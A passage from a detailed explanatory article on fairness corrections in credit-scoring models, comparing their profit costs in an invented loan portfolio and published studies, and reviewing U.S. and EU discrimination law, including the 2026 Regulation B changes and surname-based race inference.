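| Blind model | 7,200 | 6,704 | 496 | 9,200 | |
| Group recalibration | 8,000 | 7,456 | 544 | 10,400 | +13% |
| Reweighting, or averaging out the group | 10,000 | 9,128 | 872 | 8,200 | −11% |
| Equal approvals, 80% of each group | 8,000 | 7,360 | 640 | 8,000 | −13% |

Group recalibration raises profit because it gives the lender accurate PDs for all four kinds of borrower. The lender gains 800 by approving people in group A with a short-term loan and saves 400 by refusing people in group B without one. Reweighting and averaging out the group both lead the lender to also approve the 2,800 people with a short-term loan. It earns 800 on those in group A but loses 1,800 on those in group B. With equal approvals, it lends to 800 more people in group B at an average loss of 1.50 each.

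These percentages depend on the baseline. Compared with the 10,400 that a group-aware lender could earn, the blind model earns 12% less, reweighting 21% less and equal approvals 23% less. Hardt and colleagues used that kind of baseline when they compared fairness rules on the 2003 credit scores.

The costs also depend on the cutoff. If the lender lowers the cutoff for its reweighted scores to 10%, it makes its original decisions again and earns 9,200. If it earned 3.75 on a good loan and lost 21.25 on a default, it would break even at a 15% default risk. The blind model would then approve everyone, so neither reweighting nor equal approvals would cost anything. Recalibration would add 900 in profit by refusing only the riskiest 1,200 people.

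### Why AUC can hardly move while profit falls

Reweighting costs the invented lender 11% of its profit because it changes which applicants fall on each side of the cutoff. The AUC stays at exactly 0.58 because the applicants keep their order. A correction that reorders applicants with PDs of 2% and 3% lowers the AUC but doesn't change profit, because the lender approves them all anyway.

Profit is also a fairly small difference between two larger amounts. The blind model brings in 20,112 in interest and loses 10,912 to defaults. If 50 of its 7,200 loans (0.7%) went to defaulters instead of good borrowers, profit would fall by 1,250, or 14%.

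Overall accuracy, the share of correct decisions, also hides such costs because it counts a missed default and a wrongly refused good borrower as equally bad. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, reweighting barely changed accuracy but added about 82 missed cases per 10,000 members of a small, higher-risk group. In a group of 2,000 borrowers, that rate would mean about 16 more missed defaults, which would cost the invented lender around 360, or 4% of its profit, before counting any gains on other borrowers.

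Many fairness studies use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good borrowers approved and the share of bad borrowers refused. This is similar to a profit calculation, except that the ratio of good to bad borrowers determines the relative cost of each error. The portfolio has 10.5 times as many good borrowers as bad ones, so balanced accuracy treats a missed default as 10.5 times as costly as a refused good borrower. In the German data, the ratio is 2.3. The invented lender's own cost ratio is 22 ÷ 3 = 7.3.

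### Eight methods on seven datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues measured profit directly, and their results are the usual reference point. They used seven datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants, again split into two groups at age 25. They tested each correction made before or after training with four types of model and five training samples per dataset, which gives 140 results per method. The other three methods replace the model itself, so they have 35 results each. The baseline is a model tuned for profit with no fairness correction.

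The disparate impact remover changes the features so that their distributions are similar in both groups, while keeping people in the same order within each group. The prejudice remover adds a training penalty that grows as the predictions depend more on the group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess a person's group from the credit model's predictions, and trains the credit model to prevent this. The meta fair algorithm requires a chosen fairness measure to be similar in both groups.

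The first results column below shows the published averages. The second shows each method's percentage change in average profit from the baseline, calculated for each of the seven datasets from the figures in the paper's appendix and then averaged.

| Method | Profit, published average | Profit, average of seven datasets | AUC | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −23% | −16% | −3.2% | 66% smaller |
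| Disparate impact remover | −11% | −2% | +0.8% | 5% smaller |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | +7% | +0.4% | 12% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | −14% | +1% | −0.2% | 9% smaller |
| Meta fair algorithm | −7% | −7% | −3.0% | 7% larger |
| Reject-option classification | −31% | −20% | −8.6% | 75% smaller |
| Equalised odds | −60% | −38% | −16.2% | 26% smaller |
| Group Platt scaling | −27% | −2% | −0.5% | 85% larger |

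The two profit columns differ because the published figures average the percentage changes of individual runs. If a baseline model earns 0.2 cents per euro lent and the corrected model loses 0.2 cents, the change is −200%, and a few such runs can dominate the average. Reweighting, reject-option classification and equalised odds are expensive in both columns, but the costs of the other methods are much less certain.

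The Taiwanese data probably inflate the figures in the second column. On those data, all three methods that replace the model earned 37% to 39% more than the baseline. That baseline is an average over four types of model and has an AUC of 0.75, compared with about 0.79 for the replacements, so some of the gain probably comes from the weaker baseline. Without Taiwan, the prejudice remover's gain falls from 7% to 2%.

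Kozodoi and colleagues also use a different profit formula from the invented lender's. They assume that a good loan earns 26.6 cents per euro and that a default costs 27.5 cents on average, since more than half of their defaulters eventually repay in full. They also charge the lender for the interest it misses when it refuses a good borrower, so refusing a good borrower costs nearly twice as much as approving a bad one. For the invented lender, approving a bad borrower costs 7.3 times as much as refusing a good one. Their percentages may therefore not apply to a lender whose defaults are expensive.

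### When Platt scaling raised profit

Group recalibration raised profit by 13% in the portfolio, but the published average change in profit for group Platt scaling, one form of it, is −27%. The results for the seven individual datasets are closer to the portfolio's. Profit rose by 36% on the British data, by 4% on the PAKDD and GMSC data (both from data-mining competitions), and by 1% on data from the lender Home Credit. It stayed the same on the Benelux data and fell by 6% on the German data and 54% on the Taiwanese data.

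The gap in approval rates widened on all seven datasets. On the British data, it grew from 31 to 68 percentage points while profit rose from 1.80 to 2.44 cents per euro. The gains may be modest elsewhere because the baseline could use any information that helped it predict. A separate mapping for young applicants adds less to a model that can already infer age.

Small samples probably explain part of the German loss. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted the mappings on a fifth of the training data, so the German mapping for people under 25 used about 23 borrowers. The Taiwanese mapping used about 400, so sample size is a poor explanation there. The Taiwanese result also shows that AUC can be a misleading guide to profit, since AUC rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.757, while profit fell by more than half.

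### The milder frontier figures

The same paper contains much lower estimates of the cost. For each dataset, Kozodoi and colleagues kept only the runs that no other run beat on both profit and the gap in error rates. These runs form a frontier, along which a lender can reduce the gap only by giving up profit. Getting the gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, compared with the most profitable model. Removing it completely cost more than 35%.

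The averages include the bad runs, so they show what happens to a lender that picks one method and accepts whatever result it gets. The frontier shows the best results a lender could achieve by trying every method with every type of model.

The 4.9% cost is lower than a lender should expect, for two reasons. The target is loose, since the average baseline model was already below 0.2 on the German, Taiwanese and GMSC data. The researchers also picked the best runs on the same test data used for the reported results, so some of those runs were probably lucky. A lender that compares several methods and chooses one on separate data should expect a cost above 4.9% for the same target, though probably well below the averages for reweighting and reject-option classification.

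### Later studies

*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2023) found lower costs. It tested 12 methods on 21,568 loans from a Romanian bank, again comparing people under 25 with everyone else, and assumed that a good loan earns 34% and a default loses 90%. Compared with an uncorrected logistic regression, reweighting raised the ratio of the groups' approval rates from 0.18 to 0.82 and lowered profit from 0.321 to 0.319. Reject-option classification raised the ratio to 0.98, with a profit of 0.313.

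These profits appear to be returns per approved loan, which ignore how many loans the bank makes. One method had a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, which is what a lender gets by approving everyone, and a profit of 0.269. That is the average return on the whole portfolio, in which 5.7% of borrowers default:

0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.269

The uncorrected model's balanced accuracy and return imply that it approves about 71% of applicants, for a profit of roughly 0.23 per applicant. Under the study's assumptions, the bank would earn more by approving everybody. It breaks even at a default rate of 27%, so it was refusing many profitable applicants. A bank in that position can approve more young people at little or no cost.

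Fang and colleagues measured returns on mortgages for men and women, comparing models that penalize unequal effort with one that doesn't. The simpler penalty left expected losses broadly stable, while the version with knock-on effects raised them. Both penalties reduced the risk-adjusted return on capital, which is profit after expected losses divided by the capital the lender must hold against unexpected ones, but it stayed positive.

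Most other recent studies measured only how well models rank or classify borrowers. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It inferred a disadvantaged group from postcodes and surnames. Compared with a blind logistic regression, reweighting raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC only from 0.734 to 0.723. The paper concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

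That conclusion needs better evidence. The study did not measure profit, and its baseline PDs are poor. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, where lower is better) is 0.162, while giving every applicant a PD of 15.2% would score 0.129. The approval figures also conflict with the reported accuracy of 78.5%. A gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67 imply approval rates of about 17% and 12%. Because 85% of applicants repay, a model that approved so few could classify at most a third of applicants correctly.

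Nayak (2026), in *Calibrated Credit Intelligence*, reported an AUC of 0.912 on Home Credit data and a smaller approval gap between groups than boosted trees without a fairness constraint. But the system also adds a neural network and a final recalibration, so this comparison doesn't isolate the fairness constraint's effect on accuracy. The method works with any sensitive attribute. The main results measure prediction, not profit.

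Kpatcha's *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Machine Learning-Based Probability of Default Modeling* (2025) moved the cutoff on simulated and German data to trade balanced accuracy against the gaps between a privileged and an unprivileged group. Fairness improved substantially with little loss of balanced accuracy. But one of the two reference points was a cutoff of 0.5, and few lenders would approve someone with a 49% chance of default. The loss could be much larger when measured against the cutoff a lender actually uses.

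A fair model can also beat its baseline simply because the baseline is weak. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) measured fairness between men and women on five public datasets. AdaFair, a fairness-aware boosting method, was often both more accurate and fairer than the ordinary models, but those were four simple models on default settings and included no logistic regression or boosted trees.

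On the PAKDD data, AdaFair had the highest accuracy and perfect scores on five fairness measures, but its balanced accuracy was 0.5 because it put everyone in the same class. A model that does this treats men and women identically but can't help a lender decide who should get a loan.

### Is a cost inevitable?

A lender that already makes the most profitable decisions its information allows cannot earn more by adding a fairness constraint, and it will earn less if the constraint changes any decision that affects profit. Kozodoi and colleagues found a moderate conflict between profit and equality of approval rates across their models, with a rank correlation of −0.38.

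The invented lender is in this position as long as it sees only Z. It could approve everyone with Z=0 and a random share, y, of those with Z=1:

gap in approval rates = 40 × (1 − y) points

profit = 9,200 − 1,000 × y

Every 10 points off the gap therefore cost 250. Halving the gap costs 5% of profit, and closing it costs 11%.

Real lenders rarely make the most profitable decisions possible. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) bases its argument on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. Unless a company already has the equally accurate model with the least disparate impact, another will often match its accuracy with less disparate impact. The paper argues that a company can almost certainly find one with some effort.

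Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, showed that each group's size and rate of good outcomes limit the possible combinations of accuracy and approval gap. Within those limits, they found that models with a smaller gap exist in most reasonable settings. Finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but they argue that this is unlikely to stop a company from finding a better one. When they randomly generated alternative models of the same type on real datasets, some had smaller gaps on new data with no loss of accuracy.

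They also warn that a search on past data can too easily find a fairer model that seems just as accurate. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can memorise who repaid in one dataset and approve everybody in another. It would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. A claim that a fairer model is just as accurate therefore needs to be tested on data that wasn't used in the search.

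Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal profit either. The 50 loans that cost the invented lender 14% of its profit would change its overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a court or model developer might well call the two accuracies indistinguishable. To show that a fairer model doesn't reduce profit, a lender has to compare profits at the cutoff it would use.

A lender that uses the group in its decisions could narrow the approval gap in this portfolio without losing profit. If it approved all of group A, everyone in group B without a short-term loan, and 533 of the 1,200 people in group B with one, it would earn the same 9,200 as the blind model, and the approval gap would be 33 points instead of 40. The gains from accurate PDs in group A would cover the cost of the extra loans in group B. A lender that may not use the group cannot do this with Z alone.

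The two sides are partly describing different lenders. A lender with a weak model or a badly placed cutoff can often narrow the gap without losing accuracy or profit, and the Romanian bank may be an example. A lender that already uses its data well has to give up some of either, and the loss usually grows as the gap approaches zero. Better data can change this tradeoff for both. For example, of the 1,200 people in group B with a short-term loan, 984 will repay. If the lender could identify them, it would earn 2,952 by lending to them, and group B's approval rate would rise from 40% to 89%.

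## What discrimination law says about each correction

In the invented portfolio, group recalibration makes every PD accurate and raises profit by 13%. An American lender that used it would break the law if the groups were racial. Other corrections cost money but are easier to defend, because the legal risk depends mostly on when the lender uses group membership.

The main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers every kind of credit. It prohibits discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. This clearly rules out disparate treatment. It is disputed whether the Act also rules out disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that burden one group without sufficient justification. Federal regulators stopped recognising disparate impact claims under ECOA in July 2026.

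### When each correction uses the group

| Correction | When the lender uses group membership | Position under ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Group recalibration | on every application | disparate treatment |
| Separate cutoffs, or averaging scores by rank | on every application | disparate treatment |
| Taking the group out of each feature | on every application | disparate treatment |
| Reweighting | in training | contested |
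| Direct correction (Pope and Sydnor) | in training | contested |
| Fixing a feature at one value | in choosing the feature and value | contested, but less exposed |
| Comparing finished blind models | in testing | generally accepted |

The rule for the first three rows is in the official commentary to Regulation B. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a variable, but no other protected attribute. A mapping from score to PD that differs between Black and white applicants uses race as a variable, even if the underlying model does not.

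Treating applicants differently by group is disparate treatment whichever group benefits. After recalibration, the example lender refuses someone in group B without a short-term loan and approves someone in group A with the same file. If it equalises approvals instead, it approves two thirds of the group B applicants who have a short-term loan and none of the group A applicants who do. In both cases, some of the applicants it refuses would have had a better chance in the other group. The lender can't defend itself by proving that group B defaults more often, because business need can excuse disparate impact but not disparate treatment.

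Age is the exception because a lender may score it as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Federal Reserve staff found that controlling for age raised the scores of people aged 62 or over by 1.5 points on average, and a lender could lawfully keep that gain by including age as an explicit factor in the score.

### Using the group only in training

Reweighting and the direct correction produce a model that gives the same PD to any two people with the same file. Judged by that alone, nobody suffers disparate treatment. But the lender used race to set the model's weights, and some applicants would have got a different result if it hadn't.

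The direct correction, for instance, can move a person with a short-term loan ahead of a person with another feature that adds 5 points of risk. If the lender has money for only one more borrower, it will now refuse the person with the other feature. That person may belong to either group, and their group does not affect the refusal.

Legal scholars disagree about whether that person has a complaint. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that the law sometimes allows a designer to use race to decide which other information an algorithm relies on. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that many steps to remove bias are not preferences. She reasons that building a model involves many choices, so no applicant has a right to the first version the lender fits, and replacing a flawed version takes away nothing that applicants were entitled to.

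Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), concedes to the critics that fairness constraints that use race are a form of affirmative action, but argues that employment law and the Constitution leave room for it. This defence transfers poorly to lending. The Supreme Court has permitted some voluntary affirmative action in employment, but ECOA's nearest equivalent is a set of special lending programs, and regulators now bar for-profit lenders from using race-based criteria in them. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions has also weakened Bent's defence. Kim's argument holds up better after that decision because it doesn't depend on justifying a preference.

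The critics' strongest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. To discard the results lawfully, an employer needed strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A lender that discards a model because of its racial outcomes looks similar. Kim replies that the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, expecting it to count, while a lender that retrains its model before anyone applies upsets no such expectations.

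Gillis thinks it is a mistake to focus on inputs. Leaving race out can widen the gap between groups, as the college example showed, so Gillis would have regulators run a lender's model on a fixed set of applicants and examine the outcomes. That is a good argument about what the law should test, but it doesn't help a lender being sued by someone who has found race in the training code.

Reweighting is probably more open to legal challenge than the direct correction. The direct correction estimates what a short-term loan predicts within each group, so a lender can describe it as taking race out of the feature's effect. Reweighting equalises the groups' default rates in the data and shrinks correct effects along with inflated ones, which is closer to what critics call racial balancing. I know of no court that has ruled on either method in credit, so this is my prediction of which argument a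 judge would find easier to accept.

### The 2026 rule

Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test". Under this test, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. Commenters argued that the test mattered most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove.

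The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, replaces the test with a sentence stating that it does not apply under ECOA.

The dispute over whether ECOA covers disparate impact is about the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because the Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Those words refer to an action's result as well as its motive. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts "free to look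 at the effects" of a lender's practices. The CFPB decided that such reports can't make up for the missing wording.

Opponents reasonably answered that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, like ECOA, has no phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it as covering disparate impact. The Bureau replied that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse lenders who openly consider a protected attribute. The reply is careful, though the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after the original section.

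Appeals courts offer limited guidance. By the Bureau's count, two have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more assumed it without deciding. The Bureau gives the two findings little weight because those decisions did not analyse the statute's text, and it adds that one of the courts that only assumed coverage had stressed ECOA's lack of effects-based language. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could reject the Bureau's. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. Lenders have some protection in the meantime, since ECOA shields acts done in good faith under an official rule even if a court later strikes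 the rule down.

Removing the effects test would change little for the invented lender while Z is its only feature. Its blind model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, but halving that gap costs 5% of profit. Under the test, the lender could have argued that no alternative served its business as well. The test constrained lenders more when they had many features and many possible models.

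### Proxies, and corrections as proxies

The new commentary still forbids a neutral criterion if it works as a proxy for a protected attribute and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on that attribute. This covers traditional redlining but not the blind model's inflated 6.5 points, which come from the fitting procedure and not from anyone's intention.

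The word "advantaging" matters more for corrections. Suppose a lender drops a feature, or sets it to a fixed value, to approve more people from group B. The resulting criterion is neutral on its face, but the lender chose it with a racial result in mind, so a plaintiff from group A could argue that it meets the definition. The lender would answer that it was removing a proxy, not creating one. The Bureau doesn't discuss this situation, so lenders should record what error they were correcting and how they measured it. A record that the short-term loan's effect was 6.5 points and should have been 4 is a much better defence than a record that approvals for group B were too low.

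The same reasoning applies to the separate cutoffs for lower-income neighbourhoods that Meursault and colleagues tested. Neighbourhood income is not a protected attribute, so the cutoffs are not disparate treatment on their face. They would be harder to defend if the lender's documents showed it had chosen neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race.

Lenders also have more reason to worry about testing their models. Outside mortgage lending, they generally may not ask applicants their race except for a formal self-test, so they estimate it from names and addresses. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still do this to check their compliance. The Bureau declined, writing that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws that recognise disparate impact. In a passage on constitutional concerns, it also listed fair-lending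 analysis among the things that disparate impact liability compels lenders to do. The amended text does not forbid the analysis, however.

### Special purpose credit programs

American lenders used to have one lawful way to consider race in a loan decision. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, in which a lender writes a plan to serve people who would otherwise not get credit. The lender could require participants to share a protected attribute, so it could in effect set a separate cutoff for group B inside such a program.

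Under the amended rule, for-profit lenders may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a program. They may still use other protected attributes, such as age, but need evidence that, without the program, each borrower would not have received credit because of that attribute. They must also explain why a program that didn't use the attribute couldn't meet the same need. The amended rule covers only people who would not get credit, whereas an older version covered people who "probably" would not get it or would get it on worse terms.

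The limits on race and sex apply to programs run by for-profit lenders. Programs expressly authorised by law and programs run by non-profits fall under other paragraphs of the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center judged in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change practically ends the programs at for-profit lenders.

Seven federal agencies then withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 25 August). Some banks had already closed theirs, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026).

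### The challenges in court

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC. They argue that the Bureau misread the statute, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also dispute the acting director's appointment and say that this problem alone makes the rule invalid, according to the law firm Orrick's newsletter article *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

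The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the loser will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well rule" that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, lists the same three targets: the effects test, the special programs, and the weaker ban on discouraging people from applying. The two courts could disagree, which would leave lenders uncertain for longer.

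### What still reaches a lender

Disparate impact liability survives for mortgages because the Supreme Court found it in the Fair Housing Act itself, so no agency can remove it. But in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Both actions follow an April 2025 presidential order to eliminate such liability as far as possible. Private plaintiffs can still sue over mortgages.

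The invented lender makes personal loans, so the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply to it unless the loans finance housing. The lender would have to look to state law, which varies widely.

New Jersey has gone furthest in writing disparate impact into regulation. Its rule, adopted on 15 December 2025, covers home lending along with employment, housing and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026, and the account in Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, relies on the association's own filing. On that description:

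- the rule reaches credit history, minimum income requirements and automated decision tools
- a challenger may use national or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful
- in housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed

The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. The rule does push lenders toward such choices, because a lender that faces liability for small gaps has a strong reason to close them by whatever means work. But the conflict is not complete, because a lender can search for a blind model with a smaller gap without using anyone's race to decide on an application. As noted above, it is unsettled whether choosing a model for that reason is itself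 race-conscious. No judge had ruled on the suit by 4 September.

In guidance issued on 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general from other states affirmed that state and federal civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending, and promised to keep enforcing them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Massachusetts had already acted against a lender's model in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. One of the features at issue was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects, and the settlement required better oversight of them. The college default rate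 closely resembles Z, because it may help predict repayment and is unevenly spread between groups. Nobody published an estimate of how much of its effect would have remained within each group, so the case doesn't settle whether the feature was biased in the sense used here.

Before July 2026, an American lender outside the mortgage market risked liability under the effects test if it left a biased model alone, and liability for disparate treatment if it corrected the model with group data. The first risk is now much smaller under federal law. The second is at least as large as before, and the language about "advantaging" may have increased it. A lender concerned only with avoiding federal liability now has a reason to do nothing, even where correcting the effect would also improve its decisions.

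### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The effects test always ended with a comparison. If a lender could justify its practice, the remaining question was whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same need. For a scoring model, the search works as follows:

1. Train many blind models with different features, settings or training samples.
2. Apply each to the same held-out applicants, at the cutoff the lender would use.
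3. Use estimated group membership to measure the approval gap of each model.
4. Among models that predict about as well as the current one, choose the one with the smallest gap.

Lawyers have regarded the search as the safest form of correction because it uses group membership only in step 3. Some software also penalizes the gap during training, and then the objections to training with group data apply. As late as January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners were directing lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

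Step 4 is hard to apply because "about as well" has no agreed meaning. The best documented dispute concerns Upstart, whose lending model uses education and employment data as well as credit files. After a consumer group reported in 2020 that borrowers from a historically Black university might pay more than similar borrowers from elsewhere, Upstart agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found a gap in approvals for Black applicants, and alternative models that would narrow the gap but be somewhat less accurate. Upstart and the firm could not agree on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable, and the dispute was still unresolved in the final report.

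One possible rule is to ignore any loss too small to distinguish from chance. In the portfolio, halving the approval gap means lending to 1,400 more people with a short-term loan, at an average loss of 0.36 each, or about 500 in total. Because defaults vary by chance, that total has a standard error of about 320. The loss is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which most statisticians would not call significant. The rule would therefore require the lender to treat the fairer policy as equally good.

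Yet the expected loss is still 5% of profit. If the lender had four times as many loans, the loss would be 2,000 with a standard error of about 640, and the policy would be clearly worse even though its cost per loan had not changed. A rule based on statistical significance would therefore be stricter on small lenders than on large ones, because large lenders can measure their losses more precisely.

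Letting the lender set the limit on acceptable loss is no better, because a lender that accepts no loss could reject almost any alternative model. It seems more sensible to set the maximum acceptable loss in money before the search starts, and to compare models by their expected profit, stating the uncertainty. The maximum would still be a value judgement. Courts have never set one for credit models, and since July 2026 they have had fewer opportunities to do so under ECOA.

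### The European Union

European law also separates the two kinds of discrimination, calling them direct and indirect. Indirect discrimination remains unlawful there unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. EU directives apply this rule to race and ethnic origin (2000) and to sex (2004) in the supply of services to the public, including credit. A European lender therefore still has a legal reason to correct a biased feature.

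A lender in the EU can't assess an applicant by scoring their group. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal considered the case of a man whom the lender Svea Ekonomi had refused credit for an online purchase. The company had scored him on population statistics, including sex, first language, age and place of residence, without examining his own income. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly on insurance in the *Test-Achats* case (2011), striking down an exemption that let insurers price by sex if accurate statistics supported the difference. Statistical accuracy is therefore no better a defence in the EU than in the United States.

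The new Consumer Credit Directive also bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as nationality, residence, sex or ethnic origin against consumers who live legally in the EU, though lenders may offer different terms where objective criteria justify them. It also keeps data on ethnic origin out of the assessment, so both the discrimination ban and the data restriction rule out group recalibration by ethnicity.

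Reweighting and the direct correction need group labels only for past borrowers, but the General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin, probably including estimates made from names. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection, to examine training data for bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets them use special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, when that is strictly necessary to find and correct such bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed them.

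This gives European developers a narrow but explicit permission to use sensitive data for correction, which American developers lack. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can already use them to test and retrain a model under ordinary data protection rules. European banks rarely hold data on ethnicity, so a lender would still have to obtain them. The duties for high-risk credit systems don't apply until December 2027, but the ban on indirect discrimination already applies to models in use.

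## Testing a corrected model before and after launch

The calculations so far assume that the lender knows each applicant's group, whether each applicant would have repaid, and the true default rate of each kind of borrower. A real lender has to estimate all three. A correction based on a wrong estimate will also be wrong, and may still pass the lender's own tests. This section starts with the group labels, because every comparison between groups depends on them.

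### Inferred group labels

Outside the mortgage market, American lenders usually infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. The regulator uses it as well, and CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* links to its code and census data. The method applies Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

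*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) reports that 53% of people named Jackson in the census are Black. Suppose an applicant named Jackson lives in an area with 2 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 other Americans. The chance that the applicant is Black is then 0.53 × 2 ÷ (0.53 × 2 + 0.47 × 1) = 69%. If the two area figures were swapped, the chance would be 36%. Jackson is the only one of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans that belongs mostly to Black people, so estimating race from surname and area often misses Black people who live in mostly white areas.

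BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025). Overall error rates like this look low mainly because the largest group is easy to label. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names against the race reported by 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It was right for 81% of them, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 26% of the people it labelled Black had reported another race.

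Labels for a group are less accurate when the group is rarer. Greenwald and colleagues studied pandemic loans to small businesses, where about 7% of borrowers described themselves as Black. BISG missed about half of those borrowers, and nearly two thirds of the people it labelled Black were not. These error rates were high partly because the researchers drew each label at random in proportion to its probability, instead of choosing the most likely group.

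Such errors can make a measured gap smaller than the true one. Suppose the invented lender's method gives 2,000 applicants a 75% chance of belonging to group B and the other 8,000 a 6.25% chance, and labels each applicant with the likelier group. If both figures are accurate, it mislabels 500 members of each group. The blind model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. The people labelled B are three quarters B and one quarter A, so their approval rate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%. The rate for the people labelled A is 77.5%, so the measured gap is 27.5 points.

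That calculation assumes that wrongly labelled people are typical of their group. But Greenwald and colleagues found that the Black borrowers BISG missed tended to live in richer areas and have more education. If the 500 members of group B whom the lender misses all have no short-term loan (Z=0), the measured gap is 46 points, which is too large. The table compares this method with two alternatives.

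| Method | Measured gap if errors are random | Measured gap if the missed people all have Z=0 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 27.5 | 46 |
| Probabilities as weights | 19 | 32 |
| Regression on the probability | 40 | 67 |

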